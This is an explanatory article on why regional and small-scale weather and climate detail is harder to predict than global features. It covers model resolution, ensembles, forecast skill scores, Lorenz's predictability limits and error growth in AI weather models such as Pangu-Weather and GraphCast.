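# Regional and global skill in weather forecasts and climate projections, and why fine detail is harder to predict

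## Weather forecasts, climate projections and how skill is measured

A weather forecast describes the state of the atmosphere at a particular place and time, usually within the next two weeks. A climate projection describes the typical weather of a future period, often decades away, assuming a certain path for greenhouse gas emissions. Computer models produce both by solving equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. Both are more accurate for large features than for small ones. For example, a forecast can correctly place a storm system several days ahead but fail to predict the thunderstorm that floods one valley.

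In climate projections, the gap between global and regional skill can be wide enough that models get the direction of a regional change wrong. Global mean warming is approaching 1.5 °C, and scientists reliably attribute it to human activity, according to Shaw, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Regional climate change*. Global climate models have projected this warming well. In East Africa, however, the March to May "long rains" over Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda declined between 1950 and 2014, while the average of 43 global models shows a slight increase over the same years. Those models come from the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), which collects comparable runs from the world's climate models. Only a very few individual runs in CMIP collections reproduce the drying.

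The rains have since recovered. Most researchers attribute the decline mainly to slow, presumably natural swings in the temperature of the Indian and Pacific Oceans, so the mismatch alone does not prove that the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases. To distinguish a wrong response from a few decades of unusual natural variation, we need to define some terms and have a way to measure error.

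### Starting state and outside drivers

A weather forecast depends on its starting state, a best estimate of the current atmosphere that forecasters make by combining observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. A model then simulates how the atmosphere changes from there. Hurrell, Meehl and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Modeling Approach to Climate System Prediction*, describe this as an initial-value problem, in which the aim is to follow individual weather systems through time and errors in the starting state grow rapidly over several days.

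A climate projection usually starts from an arbitrary but stable state, which modellers take from a long earlier run. If two such runs begin with air temperatures a thousandth of a degree apart, within weeks their weather maps differ as much as any two maps from the same season. Their thirty-year averages for July stay much closer, because sunlight, greenhouse gases and other outside influences largely set those averages. A model can give a distribution of April rainfall in Nairobi for the decades around 2060, but nobody can project whether it will rain there on 3 April of that year.

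The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the UN climate panel's sixth assessment, distinguishes predictions from projections. A prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen, while a projection applies only under the emissions it assumes. If the world emits much less than a scenario assumes, the projection's condition is not met, so a different outcome does not mean the projection failed. A forecasting centre can score hundreds of forecasts a year, but researchers cannot yet score a projection for 2070. They instead test climate models on past decades, for which there is only one observed history.

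Seasonal and decadal forecasts fall between weather forecasts and climate projections. The ocean changes slowly, so an unusually warm tropical Pacific shifts the odds of rain in many regions for the coming season, although forecasters cannot predict the weather on a particular day months ahead. The starting state still matters, but mostly that of the ocean, ice and land rather than the air. For forecasts of a season to a year, Hurrell and colleagues list sea surface temperature, sea ice, heat in the upper ocean, soil moisture and snow cover. For a decade ahead, information from throughout the ocean may be essential, and outside drivers such as greenhouse gases also matter. Forecasters issue monthly and longer forecasts as averages because, as the US National Academies note, daily forecasts that far ahead would have little skill.

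In *From weather to climate prediction*, Latif argues that even projections for the 21st century depend on both the initial state and the changing composition of the atmosphere. The initial state of the ocean matters most in the early decades. For forecasts of single events, Hurrell and colleagues put the upper limit of predictability, as a rule of thumb, at about one life cycle of the phenomenon. That means hours for a thunderstorm, days for a mid-latitude storm and roughly a year for an El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They add that slowly changing parts of the climate system can provide some further predictability.

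### Grids, time steps and parameterisation

A numerical model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Each box holds one value for each quantity, such as temperature, humidity or a component of the wind. The model uses these values to compute how fast each quantity is changing, advances them all by a time step of several minutes, and repeats until it reaches the target date.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has refined its model's grid spacing from 208 km to 9 km and increased the number of vertical levels from 19 to 137, according to its fifty-year history. Covering the Earth's surface takes about 6 million columns of boxes at 9 km, compared with about 50,000 at 100 km. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of columns and usually requires a shorter time step too, so the amount of computation rises roughly eightfold. Climate models keep coarser grids mainly because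 they must simulate a century or more, often many times over, while each weather forecast run covers 15 days.

Much of the weather happens at scales smaller than a model's grid boxes. A cumulus cloud may be less than a kilometre wide, which is too small for either a 100 km or a 9 km grid to resolve. The model instead uses a parameterisation, a formula that takes the average temperature, humidity and wind in a box and estimates how the clouds that would probably form there affect rainfall, the upward movement of heat and the sunlight reaching the ground. ECMWF lists parameterisations for convection, clouds, radiation, turbulence, the land surface and lakes, among others. Its 9 km forecasts compute radiation on a coarser grid of about 55 km.

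All such formulas assume that the box averages determine the statistics of what happens inside the box. Hurrell and colleagues warn that this may be seriously wrong in many cases. Of two boxes with identical averages, one can hold scattered showers and the other an organised line of storms, which heat the air differently. A common symptom in the models they discuss is summer rain over land that starts too early in the day and is too weak. The problem persists at 9 km, where the upgrade that ECMWF (2026) announced on 12 May revised the convection scheme to reduce excessive stationary rainfall and to carry showers more realistically from the sea across the land.

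A model also resolves less detail than its grid spacing suggests. A wave needs at least two grid points per wavelength to appear at all, and with only two or three, the model represents its shape and speed poorly. Models also damp their smallest motions, leaving them with less energy than observed. *Evaluating mesoscale NWP models using kinetic energy spectra* uses this energy deficit to define a model's effective resolution.

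*Effective spectral resolution of ECMWF atmospheric forecast models* (Abdalla and colleagues, 2013) measured effective resolution by comparing the variability of modelled surface wind over the ocean with that of satellite radar winds at each scale. ECMWF's model at the time had a 16 km grid and matched the satellite only for features longer than about 120 km. A 10 km version matched down to about 75 km, and a 5 km version, tested on only a few cases, down to 30–40 km. Each limit is about eight grid spacings. Features three to five spacings long had at least half their real variability, so they carry some information. The ratio depends on the model. *Compatibility of High Resolution Terrain with High Resolution Model Grid* cites seven spacings for WRF, a widely used regional model.

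ECMWF's presentation of its May 2026 upgrade indicates that the grid stayed at 9 km. AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on past examples to step the atmosphere forward in time, tend to be coarser. ECMWF's AI ensemble has a grid of about 31 km. For climate, Roberts, Reed and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Resolution Model Intercomparison Project phase 2 (HighResMIP2) towards CMIP7* that the vast majority of CMIP6 models used 100–200 km in the atmosphere, and they expect the same of CMIP7, the current phase. High-resolution global runs have used 25–50 km, and the aim is now about 10 km. Regional climate models, which cover a limited area and take the conditions at its edges from a global model, often have similar spacings. Regional weather models use finer grids still, of about 3 km in the WRF experiments over Korea that the terrain paper describes.

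The last column below uses the ratio of eight from Abdalla and colleagues. That ratio was measured on ECMWF's model, so it is only a rough guide for the climate models.

| Global model | Grid spacing | Smallest fully resolved feature |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, to 15 days | about 9 km | about 70 km |
| ECMWF sub-seasonal and seasonal forecasts | about 36 km | about 290 km |
| High-resolution climate models | 25–50 km | 200–400 km |
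| Most CMIP6 climate models | 100–200 km | 800–1,600 km |

By this estimate, the smallest rain pattern that a typical climate model represents in full is nearly as wide as Kenya.

### Ensembles, reanalyses and the forced response

A single run gives one possible outcome, so modelling centres run many. An ensemble is a set of simulations that differ in starting state, model or assumed emissions, and its spread gives an estimate of the uncertainty. ECMWF's 15-day ensemble has one unperturbed control run and 50 others with slightly altered starting states and small random changes to the model's physics. Its sub-seasonal ensemble has 100 members besides the control and, according to Owens in the ECMWF user guide, runs to 46 days, while seasonal forecasts run to 7 months and, once a quarter, to 13 months.

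In climate research, the meaning of an ensemble's spread depends on how the ensemble is built. The IPCC glossary distinguishes between ensembles that run one model from different starting states and ensembles that combine several models. The spread of the first kind comes from the climate's own fluctuations, while the spread of the second also includes differences between models. A third design varies uncertain numbers within one model's parameterisations. In all three designs, an error shared by every member can be found only by comparing the results with observations.

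Internal variability is the climate's own fluctuations, which would continue even if greenhouse gases, the sun and volcanoes all held steady. Natural variability also includes the effects of volcanoes and the sun. The forced response is the part of a change that outside drivers cause. Researchers estimate it by averaging many runs of one model. The drivers are the same in every run, so their effect remains in the average, while the internal fluctuations differ randomly between runs and largely cancel. If rainfall trends in a region vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2% per decade, the average of 50 runs has a random error of 2/√50, or about 0.3% per decade. The real world has had only one run, so its trend contains both the forced response and internal variability. Comparing it directly with an ensemble average, as readers might in the East African case, means comparing a trend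 that includes internal variability with one that mostly excludes it.

Observations have gaps, so much of this work relies on reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by running old observations through one fixed, modern forecasting system. The resulting maps are complete, and changes of forecast model do not distort them, though changes in the observing network still can. Resolution also limits reanalysis, but grids are getting finer. ECMWF (2025) gives a grid spacing of 14 km for ERA6, its next reanalysis.

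Reanalysis also provides climatology, the long-term statistics of weather for a place and season. The traditional averaging period is 30 years, but forecasters use others. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) used 20 years of reanalysis, taking sequences that began on five dates around the forecast's calendar date in each year. It treated the resulting 100 sequences as a 100-member ensemble forecast. Anyone could issue such a forecast without a weather model, so it is a fair baseline for judging forecasts that use one.

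### Four measures

For example, three towns might have normal temperatures for the date of 10, 12 and 8 °C. The forecast is 12, 11 and 9 °C, and the measured temperatures are 13, 10 and 7 °C.

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the miss, with large misses weighted heavily. For N forecasts f and observations o,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (f − o)² ].

The errors are −1, +1 and +2, their squares average 2, and the RMSE is 1.4 °C. Whether that is good depends on how hard the day was to forecast, so a skill score compares the mean square error (MSE) with that of a reference:

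Skill score = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(reference).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Climatology would have had errors of −3, +2 and +1, for a mean square error of 4.67, so a forecast with a mean square error of 2 has a skill score of 1 − 2/4.67 = 0.57. The score depends heavily on the choice of reference. Measured against the annual average, a forecast of "warm in July" would show skill in most of Europe without containing any information about this particular July.

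Anomaly correlation asks whether the pattern of departures from normal is right. With c for the climatological value,

AC = Σ (f − c)(o − c) / √[ Σ (f − c)² × Σ (o − c)² ].

The forecast anomalies are +2, −1 and +1, and the observed ones are +3, −2 and −1. The numerator is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, the denominator is √(6 × 14) = 9.2, and the correlation is 0.76. Doubling every forecast anomaly leaves the correlation at 0.76 but raises the RMSE to 1.8 °C and lowers the skill score to 0.29. A forecast can therefore have a high anomaly correlation even when its anomalies are quite the wrong size.

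When forecast and observed anomalies average zero and have the same variance σ², the mean square error is 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between them. Climatology has an error of σ², so a single forecast matches it at r = 0.5. When r falls to zero, the forecast's error is 2σ², twice that of climatology, because it still predicts definite storms but in the wrong places. Buizza and Leutbecher give this as a reason to judge long forecasts by ensembles, which can spread out as confidence falls.

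Judging an ensemble takes a score for probabilities, and the usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − o)]² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, and H is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. The score is the squared gap between the two curves, added up along the x-axis. It has the same units as the forecast quantity, and lower is better. Suppose three ensemble members give 2, 4 and 6 °C and the observation is 5 °C. From 2 to 4 °C the forecast probability is 1/3 and the step is 0, which contributes 2 × 1/9. From 4 to 5 °C the probability is 2/3 and the step is still 0, which contributes 4/9. From 5 to 6 °C the probability is still 2/3 but the step is 1, so the gap is 1/3, which contributes 1/9. The total is 0.78 °C. For a single-valued forecast the CRPS is the absolute error, so issuing only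 the ensemble average of 4 °C would have scored 1.0 °C. The score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating probabilities other than the ones they believe.

Buizza and Leutbecher illustrate it with the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its surface value. This height is around 5.5 km and shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. In their schematic, the observed value is 560 (in tens of metres), and climatology centres on 550 with a standard deviation of 8. They report a CRPS of 7.4 for climatology, 3.8 for a long-range forecast centred on 555 with a standard deviation of 6, 1.9 for a shorter-range forecast centred on 558 with a standard deviation of 4, and 0.3 for the shortest-range forecast, centred on 561 with a standard deviation of 2. Relative to climatology, the three forecasts have skill scores of 0.49,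 0.74 and 0.96.

### What a skill figure refers to

Skill is measured for a particular quantity, area, averaging period and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), not for a model as a whole. The IPCC glossary makes a related point about scores: "No single measure can summarize all aspects of forecast quality". Temperature averaged over the planet and spring rainfall averaged over three countries differ in both quantity and area, so success in predicting one is weak evidence of success in predicting the other.

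Buizza and Leutbecher show that, even within one forecasting system, how far ahead forecasts have skill varies with the quantity being forecast. They took 107 ECMWF ensemble forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013 and found, for each quantity, the lead time at which the CRPS stopped being significantly better than climatology's. This limit was 15.5 days for west–east wind about 1.5 km up in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, close to the often-quoted limit of two weeks, and 28 days for temperature about 12 km up in the northern hemisphere. For southern temperature at 1.5 km, it was 16.5 days for values at a single moment and 25 days for eight-day averages.

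How long forecasts had skill also depended on the scoring method. For the 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere, a single forecast scored by RMSE had skill for 17 days, and the full ensemble scored by CRPS had skill for 22. In the southern hemisphere, the single forecast had skill for longer, at 21.5 days compared with 19 for the ensemble. All these figures are corrected for the model's average error at each place, season and lead time. Without that correction, the limit for tropical temperature at 1.5 km drops from 22 days to 12.5.

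## How small errors grow and limit weather forecasts

A forecast always starts with errors, because instruments are imperfect and weather stations are too far apart to record every gust or cloud. How long the forecast stays useful depends on how fast small errors grow, and on whether errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones.

### Doubling times

In the simplest picture, every small error grows at the same rate. If an error e₀ doubles every d days, its size after t days is

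e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d).

The forecast stays useful until the error grows from its starting size e₀ to some tolerable size e*, which takes d × log₂(e*/e₀) days, where d is the number of days the error takes to double. If errors double every three days and the starting error is an eighth of the tolerable one, the forecast lasts nine days. Halving the starting error extends it to twelve days, and halving it again extends it to fifteen. Each halving adds d days, so in this picture better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely, limited only by cost.

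Early estimates of d, the time small errors take to double, were encouraging. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1982) recalled that his 1965 model, which described the atmosphere with 28 numbers, gave about four days. Charney and colleagues (1966) reviewed tests with the first global models and chose five days. Smagorinsky (1969), using a nine-level model that included moisture, found three days.

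Lorenz then measured how fast errors grow in a working forecast system. ECMWF was by then issuing forecasts for one to ten days ahead every day, so he could compare forecasts made on different days for the same date without running the model again. Monday's forecast for Tuesday differs a little from ECMWF's best estimate of Tuesday's weather. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday differ by more. The ratio of the second difference to the first shows how much a difference grows in a day.

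Over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, the smallest average gap in 500 hPa height was 25 m, and it took about 3.5 days to double. Gaps of that size were already slowing down, because two forecasts cannot on average differ by more than two randomly chosen winter maps do. Lorenz allowed for this with the equation

de/dt = ae − be².

With the first term alone, errors would double every (ln 2)/a days. The second term stops the growth at e = a/b, about 110 m in this fit. For very small errors, the fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days over the globe. This fell to 1.85 days when Lorenz corrected the model's average and variability and looked only at the northern hemisphere, where it was winter.

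Simmons and Hollingsworth (2002), in *Some Aspects of the Improvement in Skill of Numerical Weather Prediction*, repeated the exercise with two more decades of ECMWF forecasts. For the five northern winters up to 2000–01, they found doubling times of about 1.5 days, measured two days into the forecast.

Errors grew faster as the models improved. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, links the shorter doubling times to finer grids and better parameterisations, which gave the models more realistic activity at all scales. Earlier models had too little activity, and their errors grew too slowly. Lorenz had described this possibility in 1982 as a "pessimistic view", in which each more realistic model would have a shorter doubling time and bring the forecast limit closer.

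Faster error growth also reduces the benefit of a more accurate starting state. Simmons and Hollingsworth report that between the winters of 1981 and 2001, the error in ECMWF's northern hemisphere forecasts fell by about 60% at one day ahead but by only about 25% at ten days.

A single growth rate also no longer fitted their figures. In the winter of 2000–01, errors doubled in 1.14 days at the start of the forecast and in 1.76 days by day four, even with the slowdown near saturation left out. Simmons and Hollingsworth thought it plausible that ECMWF's improvements had removed large-scale errors more effectively than small, fast-growing ones. If so, the errors that remained after each improvement included those that double soonest, and halving the error again would extend the forecast by less time than the previous halving did.

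### How errors climb from small scales to large

Lorenz had worked out the theory behind this in the 1960s. Thunderstorms and squall lines can double in strength within hours or less, and he did not expect any regular global network ever to record them in detail. A forecast that puts a thunderstorm in the wrong place also puts the storm's heat in the wrong place. In high-resolution simulations summarised by Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, the disturbance then spreads outwards as gravity waves, the larger-scale winds adjust to it, and the error grows within weather systems thousands of kilometres across.

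*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that such a flow can obey exact laws and still be indistinguishable, to any observer, from one whose laws include randomness. Two nearly identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, and reducing the initial difference would not lengthen that time.

Whether a fluid behaves this way depends on how its kinetic energy is spread over large and small eddies. The energy spectrum E(k) describes this. Here k is the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a larger k means smaller features. Eddies of size 1/k hold energy of roughly k × E(k), and their typical wind speed is the square root of that. Dividing size by speed gives the turnover time, which is how long the air takes to move across an eddy:

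τ(k) ≈ (1/k) / √(kE(k)) = [k³E(k)]^(−1/2).

An error takes about one turnover time to completely ruin the forecast of an eddy and start affecting eddies twice as large. The time it takes to spread from the smallest eddies to the largest is therefore roughly the sum of the turnover times at each doubling of size.

Lorenz took E(k) to be proportional to k^(−5/3), the spectrum of three-dimensional turbulence. Then k³E(k) grows as k^(4/3), and τ shrinks as k^(−2/3). Each halving of eddy size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the largest eddies turn over in time T, the total is

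T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. Five size classes, from the largest eddies down to those a sixteenth as wide, account for 90% of it. If the first error is in eddies a thousandth as wide as the largest, removing it and leaving only errors in smaller eddies extends the forecast limit by about 1%. If T is five days, for example, no improvement in the observations could extend the limit beyond 13.5 days.

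If E(k) is instead proportional to k^(−3), then k³E(k) is constant, so eddies of every size turn over in the same time T. An error that starts ten halvings below the largest scale takes about 10T to reach it, and one that starts twenty halvings below takes about 20T. The total time has no upper limit, and each improvement in the observations extends the forecast by as much as the one before, as in the single-rate picture. The limit is finite only for spectra shallower than k^(−3).

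Turnover times are only rough, so this argument shows that a limit exists without fixing it in days. For that, Lorenz divided the atmosphere's motions into bands, each covering a factor of two in size, and solved

d²Z/dt² = CZ,

where Z lists the error energy in each band. The matrix C sets how strongly errors in one band feed errors in the others, and it depends only on the assumed energy spectrum. Once a band's error is as large as it can get, the calculation holds it there while it goes on disturbing the rest. In one configuration, Buizza and Leutbecher report, Lorenz found a limit of 16.8 days.

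Lorenz's 1969 paper mentions the flap of a sea gull's wings, the image that later became the butterfly. Tim Palmer argues in Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that many accounts are mistaken in tracing the butterfly effect to Lorenz's better-known 1963 paper. The 1963 equations are chaotic but do not describe how flows of different sizes interact. Errors in them grow at one typical rate, so a smaller starting error always allows a longer forecast. In his 1972 butterfly talk, Lorenz was describing the 1969 result.

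### Which spectrum, and what the model left out

Lorenz's choice of spectrum drew the most criticism. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, describe the main objection: he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of whole weather systems. Flow at that scale is close to two-dimensional, and its spectrum is closer to k^(−3). Commercial aircraft measurements published by Nastrom and Gage in 1985 show the spectrum changing from about k^(−3) at longer wavelengths to about k^(−5/3) at shorter ones, with the transition at about 400 km.

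The real atmosphere has both a steep range and, at smaller scales, a −5/3 range. Whether the sum of error-growth times converges depends on the smallest scales, where the spectrum is −5/3, so forecasts still have a finite limit. The number of days could still change, because errors spread through the steep range without the speed-up that a −5/3 spectrum gives.

In *Impact of the mesoscale range on error growth*, Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2020) reran Lorenz's equations with the combined spectrum. They used 21 bands, reaching down to eddies about 20 m across, and started with a small error in the smallest band. The table shows how long errors in features of each size take to reach their maximum.

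| Size of feature | Time until the forecast of it is worthless |
|---|---|
| 20,000–40,000 km | 20.1 days |
| 5,000–10,000 km | 12.6 days |
| 1,250–2,500 km | 8.7 days |
| 313–625 km | 5.3 days |
| 78–156 km | 3.5 days |
| 20–39 km | 1.2 days |
| 5–10 km | 10.8 hours |
| 1.2–2.4 km | 4.9 hours |
| 19–38 m | 41 minutes |

These times assume a perfect model and almost perfect observations. Real forecasts start with much larger errors and lose their detail sooner. In the table, an error that starts at 20 m ruins features of around 100 km after three and a half days. A forecast that starts with no information about features that size therefore loses only about three and a half days of range compared with one that starts with nearly perfect information down to 20 m. Most of the 20 days comes from the slow growth of errors in large systems.

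Leung and colleagues also ran a simplified two-dimensional atmosphere at four resolutions, with pairs of runs that differed by 1% at one scale. Errors grew faster at smaller scales, but the increase was much smaller than the turnover-time formula predicts. For a −5/3 spectrum, the formula predicts that the growth rate rises more than fourfold for each tenfold reduction in size. The steep spectrum at large scales seems to slow error growth well into the shallow range, down to features of about 20 km. A model needs a grid of a few kilometres to capture the fast growth below that size. ECMWF's 9 km ensemble, which fully resolves features down to about 70 km, is too coarse.

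Another objection is that the smallest scales may not matter much in practice, because real forecasts also start with errors in large features. In ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting states differed most at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of small-scale weather.

Large eddies hold far more energy than small ones. With a −5/3 spectrum, typical wind speeds in 1,000 km eddies are 4.6 times those in 10 km eddies, so a wind error of about 22% in the large eddies has as much energy as getting the small ones entirely wrong. Such errors also spread quickly to smaller scales. When Leung and colleagues put the starting error in the largest band, or spread it across all bands, it grew in much the same way as before.

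This changes what forecasters should work on first, but it does not remove the limit. Even if they eliminated all the large-scale errors, small-scale errors would grow and create new ones. Lorenz estimated that within a day or so, these new errors would be as large as those left by the observing systems of his time.

Lorenz's model also omits friction and baroclinic processes, through which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a series of papers by Shen and colleagues, who argue that the model illustrates chaos well but is poorly suited to estimating how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Lorenz later accepted this criticism, according to Vonich and Hakim. They trace the familiar two-week limit to the five-day error-doubling time of Charney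 and colleagues, which others extrapolated.

*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used the equations for frictionless two-dimensional flow to argue that the full nonlinear interaction of many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable rather than less. That result applies to an idealised fluid without storms or moisture, so it carries less weight than experiments with full atmospheric models.

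### Later estimates of the limit

Those experiments mostly use pairs of runs known as perfect twins. Researchers run a model once and treat the result as the truth, then run the same model again from a very slightly different starting state. Because the same model produced the "truth", the second run has no model error, and any difference between the runs comes from the starting state.

Judt (2018, 2020) studied error growth with a global model fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly, and Selz (2019) ran similar experiments. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Judt also found that errors grew at a fairly uniform rate across scales, which is what a k^(−3) spectrum would produce.

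Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that the limit for forecasting mid-latitude weather would be about 15 days if the errors in today's starting states were ten times smaller. Cutting errors tenfold is the same as halving them 3.3 times, so if errors double every day and a half, the reduction would extend forecasts by only about five days.

Flaws in the model affect all these estimates. Errors grow too slowly in a model with too little small-scale activity, which makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Buizza estimated the size of this problem for ECMWF by scoring forecasts from the winter of 2007–08 against both analyses of the real weather and the model's own high-resolution runs. For 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere, the error reached 95% of its maximum after 15.2 days when measured against the analyses, and about a day later when measured against the model's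 own runs.

He also repeated the forecasts at six grid spacings from 210 km to 25 km, always starting from the same analysis. Finer grids clearly helped up to about day three. The benefit was weaker around day seven and undetectable at long range, as one would expect if forecasts lose skill because errors grow rather than because the grid lacks detail.

Conventional models suggest that a single forecast can predict the day-to-day position of mid-latitude weather systems for a limited time, with most estimates between about 15 and 17 days. Buizza and Leutbecher found skill beyond three weeks, but this does not contradict those estimates because they mostly scored whole ensembles rather than single forecasts. Large, slow features of the atmosphere and ocean also help extend skill. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) describes predictability passing from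 these features to smaller scales while errors spread from small scales to larger ones, with a balance that varies by quantity, region and season.

### The missing butterfly effect in AI models

AI weather models have reopened the question because errors grow differently in them. Most learn from ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, which comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km. They typically step forward 6 to 24 hours at a time.

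Selz and Craig (2023) ran ensembles with starting differences of various sizes in Pangu-Weather, one of the first AI models to compete with conventional forecasts, and compared the results with those from ICON, a conventional model on a 20 km grid. In ICON, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two and began to catch up with the larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in Lorenz's 1969 sense. In Pangu-Weather, small differences grew no faster than large ones, so reducing the starting error would keep extending how far ahead the model could forecast. Pangu-Weather is still chaotic, with errors doubling in about a day, but it lacks the very fast growth of small errors that sets a finite limit on prediction. In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found that AI models of quite different designs also lack this fast growth, and they suspected that the training data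 was the cause.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested that suspicion on a small artificial system called Lorenz 96, with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale weather. They trained six forecasting networks of identical design. Three received only the slow variables and three received both kinds. Within each group, one network used a long time step, one a medium step and one a short step.

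The network with the least information, given only slow variables at long time steps, behaved like today's AI weather models. It forecast the slow variables well and showed no butterfly effect. The network with complete data reproduced the true system's rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All six networks used the same design and training objective, so neither can explain the difference.

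Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Earlier studies had relied on the longer steps or mixed them. When the team ran each network alone, small differences grew rapidly in the 1-hour version, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones. Its forecasts were also much worse. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height fell to 0.6, a common threshold for a useful forecast, after 2.0 days with the 1-hour step, compared with 9.3 days with the 24-hour step.

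They argue that coarse data help because a network that is never shown individual clouds can still learn the clouds' average effect on the large-scale flow, much as a parameterisation represents it, without picking up the errors that clouds amplify. This would account for some of the surprising accuracy of AI forecasts.

The Lorenz 96 experiments support this better than the Pangu-Weather result does. The 1-hour network feeds its output back into itself 24 times per forecast day, so its small errors have more chances to accumulate than those of the 24-hour network, which runs once. This may explain some of the drop to 2.0 days. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step made little difference to error growth as long as the fast variables were missing, but in Pangu-Weather it was the only change. The 1-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. In conventional models,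 the fastest early error growth occurs where it is raining, but in the 1-hour network this was not always the case. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not equate it with the real butterfly effect.

The team also trained networks to run backwards and predict past weather from present weather. With ERA5 data, these networks had skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Backward prediction should fail almost at once in a system with friction, because reversing friction makes the smallest errors grow extremely fast. The networks' success is further evidence that they have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

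Chen and colleagues compared ECMWF's conventional ensemble with 50-member ensembles from four newer AI models designed to produce ensembles. These were GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, a hybrid with a conventional core for the large-scale flow. In all four, the largest spread shifted to larger features over time, as theory predicts. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales poorly.

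The evidence for that conclusion is weak for most of the models. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the spread in GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS was already near its maximum at the first time step, as it was in ECMWF's ensemble, so it had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM started with a much smaller spread, less than a tenth of ECMWF's, and it did not catch up. The evidence is also limited because all the forecasts began on the same date, 26 June 2021.

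The same comparison gives clearer evidence of a different fault. In ECMWF's ensemble, the smallest resolved features lost energy over the five days. NeuralGCM reproduced this loss more weakly, while in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up at small scales instead.

### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim argue that the missing growth may not be a defect, because small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly and the atmosphere may be more predictable than the twin experiments suggest. To test this, they looked for starting states from which an AI model's forecast would stay close to the real weather for as long as possible.

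The experiment used a small version of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, with a grid of 1°, or about 110 km. The model was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, and the experiment covered 2020. The procedure starts with an ordinary forecast from the ERA5 state for a given date and compares it, at every six-hour step, with ERA5's record of what happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can trace the error backwards through all the steps and calculate how each number in the starting state contributed to it. The procedure then adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce the error and runs the forecast again.

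Fitting a long forecast all at once is difficult, so Vonich and Hakim began with the first two days and extended the window three days at a time, with 25 to 100 rounds of adjustment at each stage. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, with windows of up to 14 days. For 61 of the dates, they extended the window to 32 days. The longer fits required higher numerical precision because matching later weather required finer adjustments to the starting state.

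At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less mean square error than forecasts from the ordinary ERA5 states, or about 63% less RMSE. All 732 improved by at least 77%. In the set fitted to 32 days, a 15-day forecast was about as accurate as an ordinary 5-day one. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and significantly higher than in the ordinary forecasts for 33 days. The adjusted forecasts kept realistic variability in most quantities, so smoothing does not explain the improvement. Twelve cases with a different reanalysis, NASA's MERRA-2, gave similar gains.

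The procedure uses the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state, so it is possible only after those weeks have passed, and none of the runs was a forecast. The runs show that, for each date tested, there is a starting state near the ERA5 one from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month.

Such a state is not necessarily closer to the truth. The fit can adjust roughly ten million numbers, and small changes at the start have large effects later in a chaotic model, so the fit has a lot of control over the forecast. It can correct errors in ERA5, but it can also introduce new errors that cancel GraphCast's own. Correcting ERA5 should help any good model, while the cancelling errors should help only GraphCast.

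To test whether the improvement carried over to another model, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. The average reduction in its mean square error for 500 hPa height peaked at 21% four days into the forecast, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The test put Pangu-Weather at some disadvantage, because it could use only one of the two time levels that GraphCast starts from and has no input for vertical wind or precipitation. Even so, a large part of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast. In an earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Vonich and Hakim had found similar ten-day gains in both models, but that result did not hold in the larger sample.

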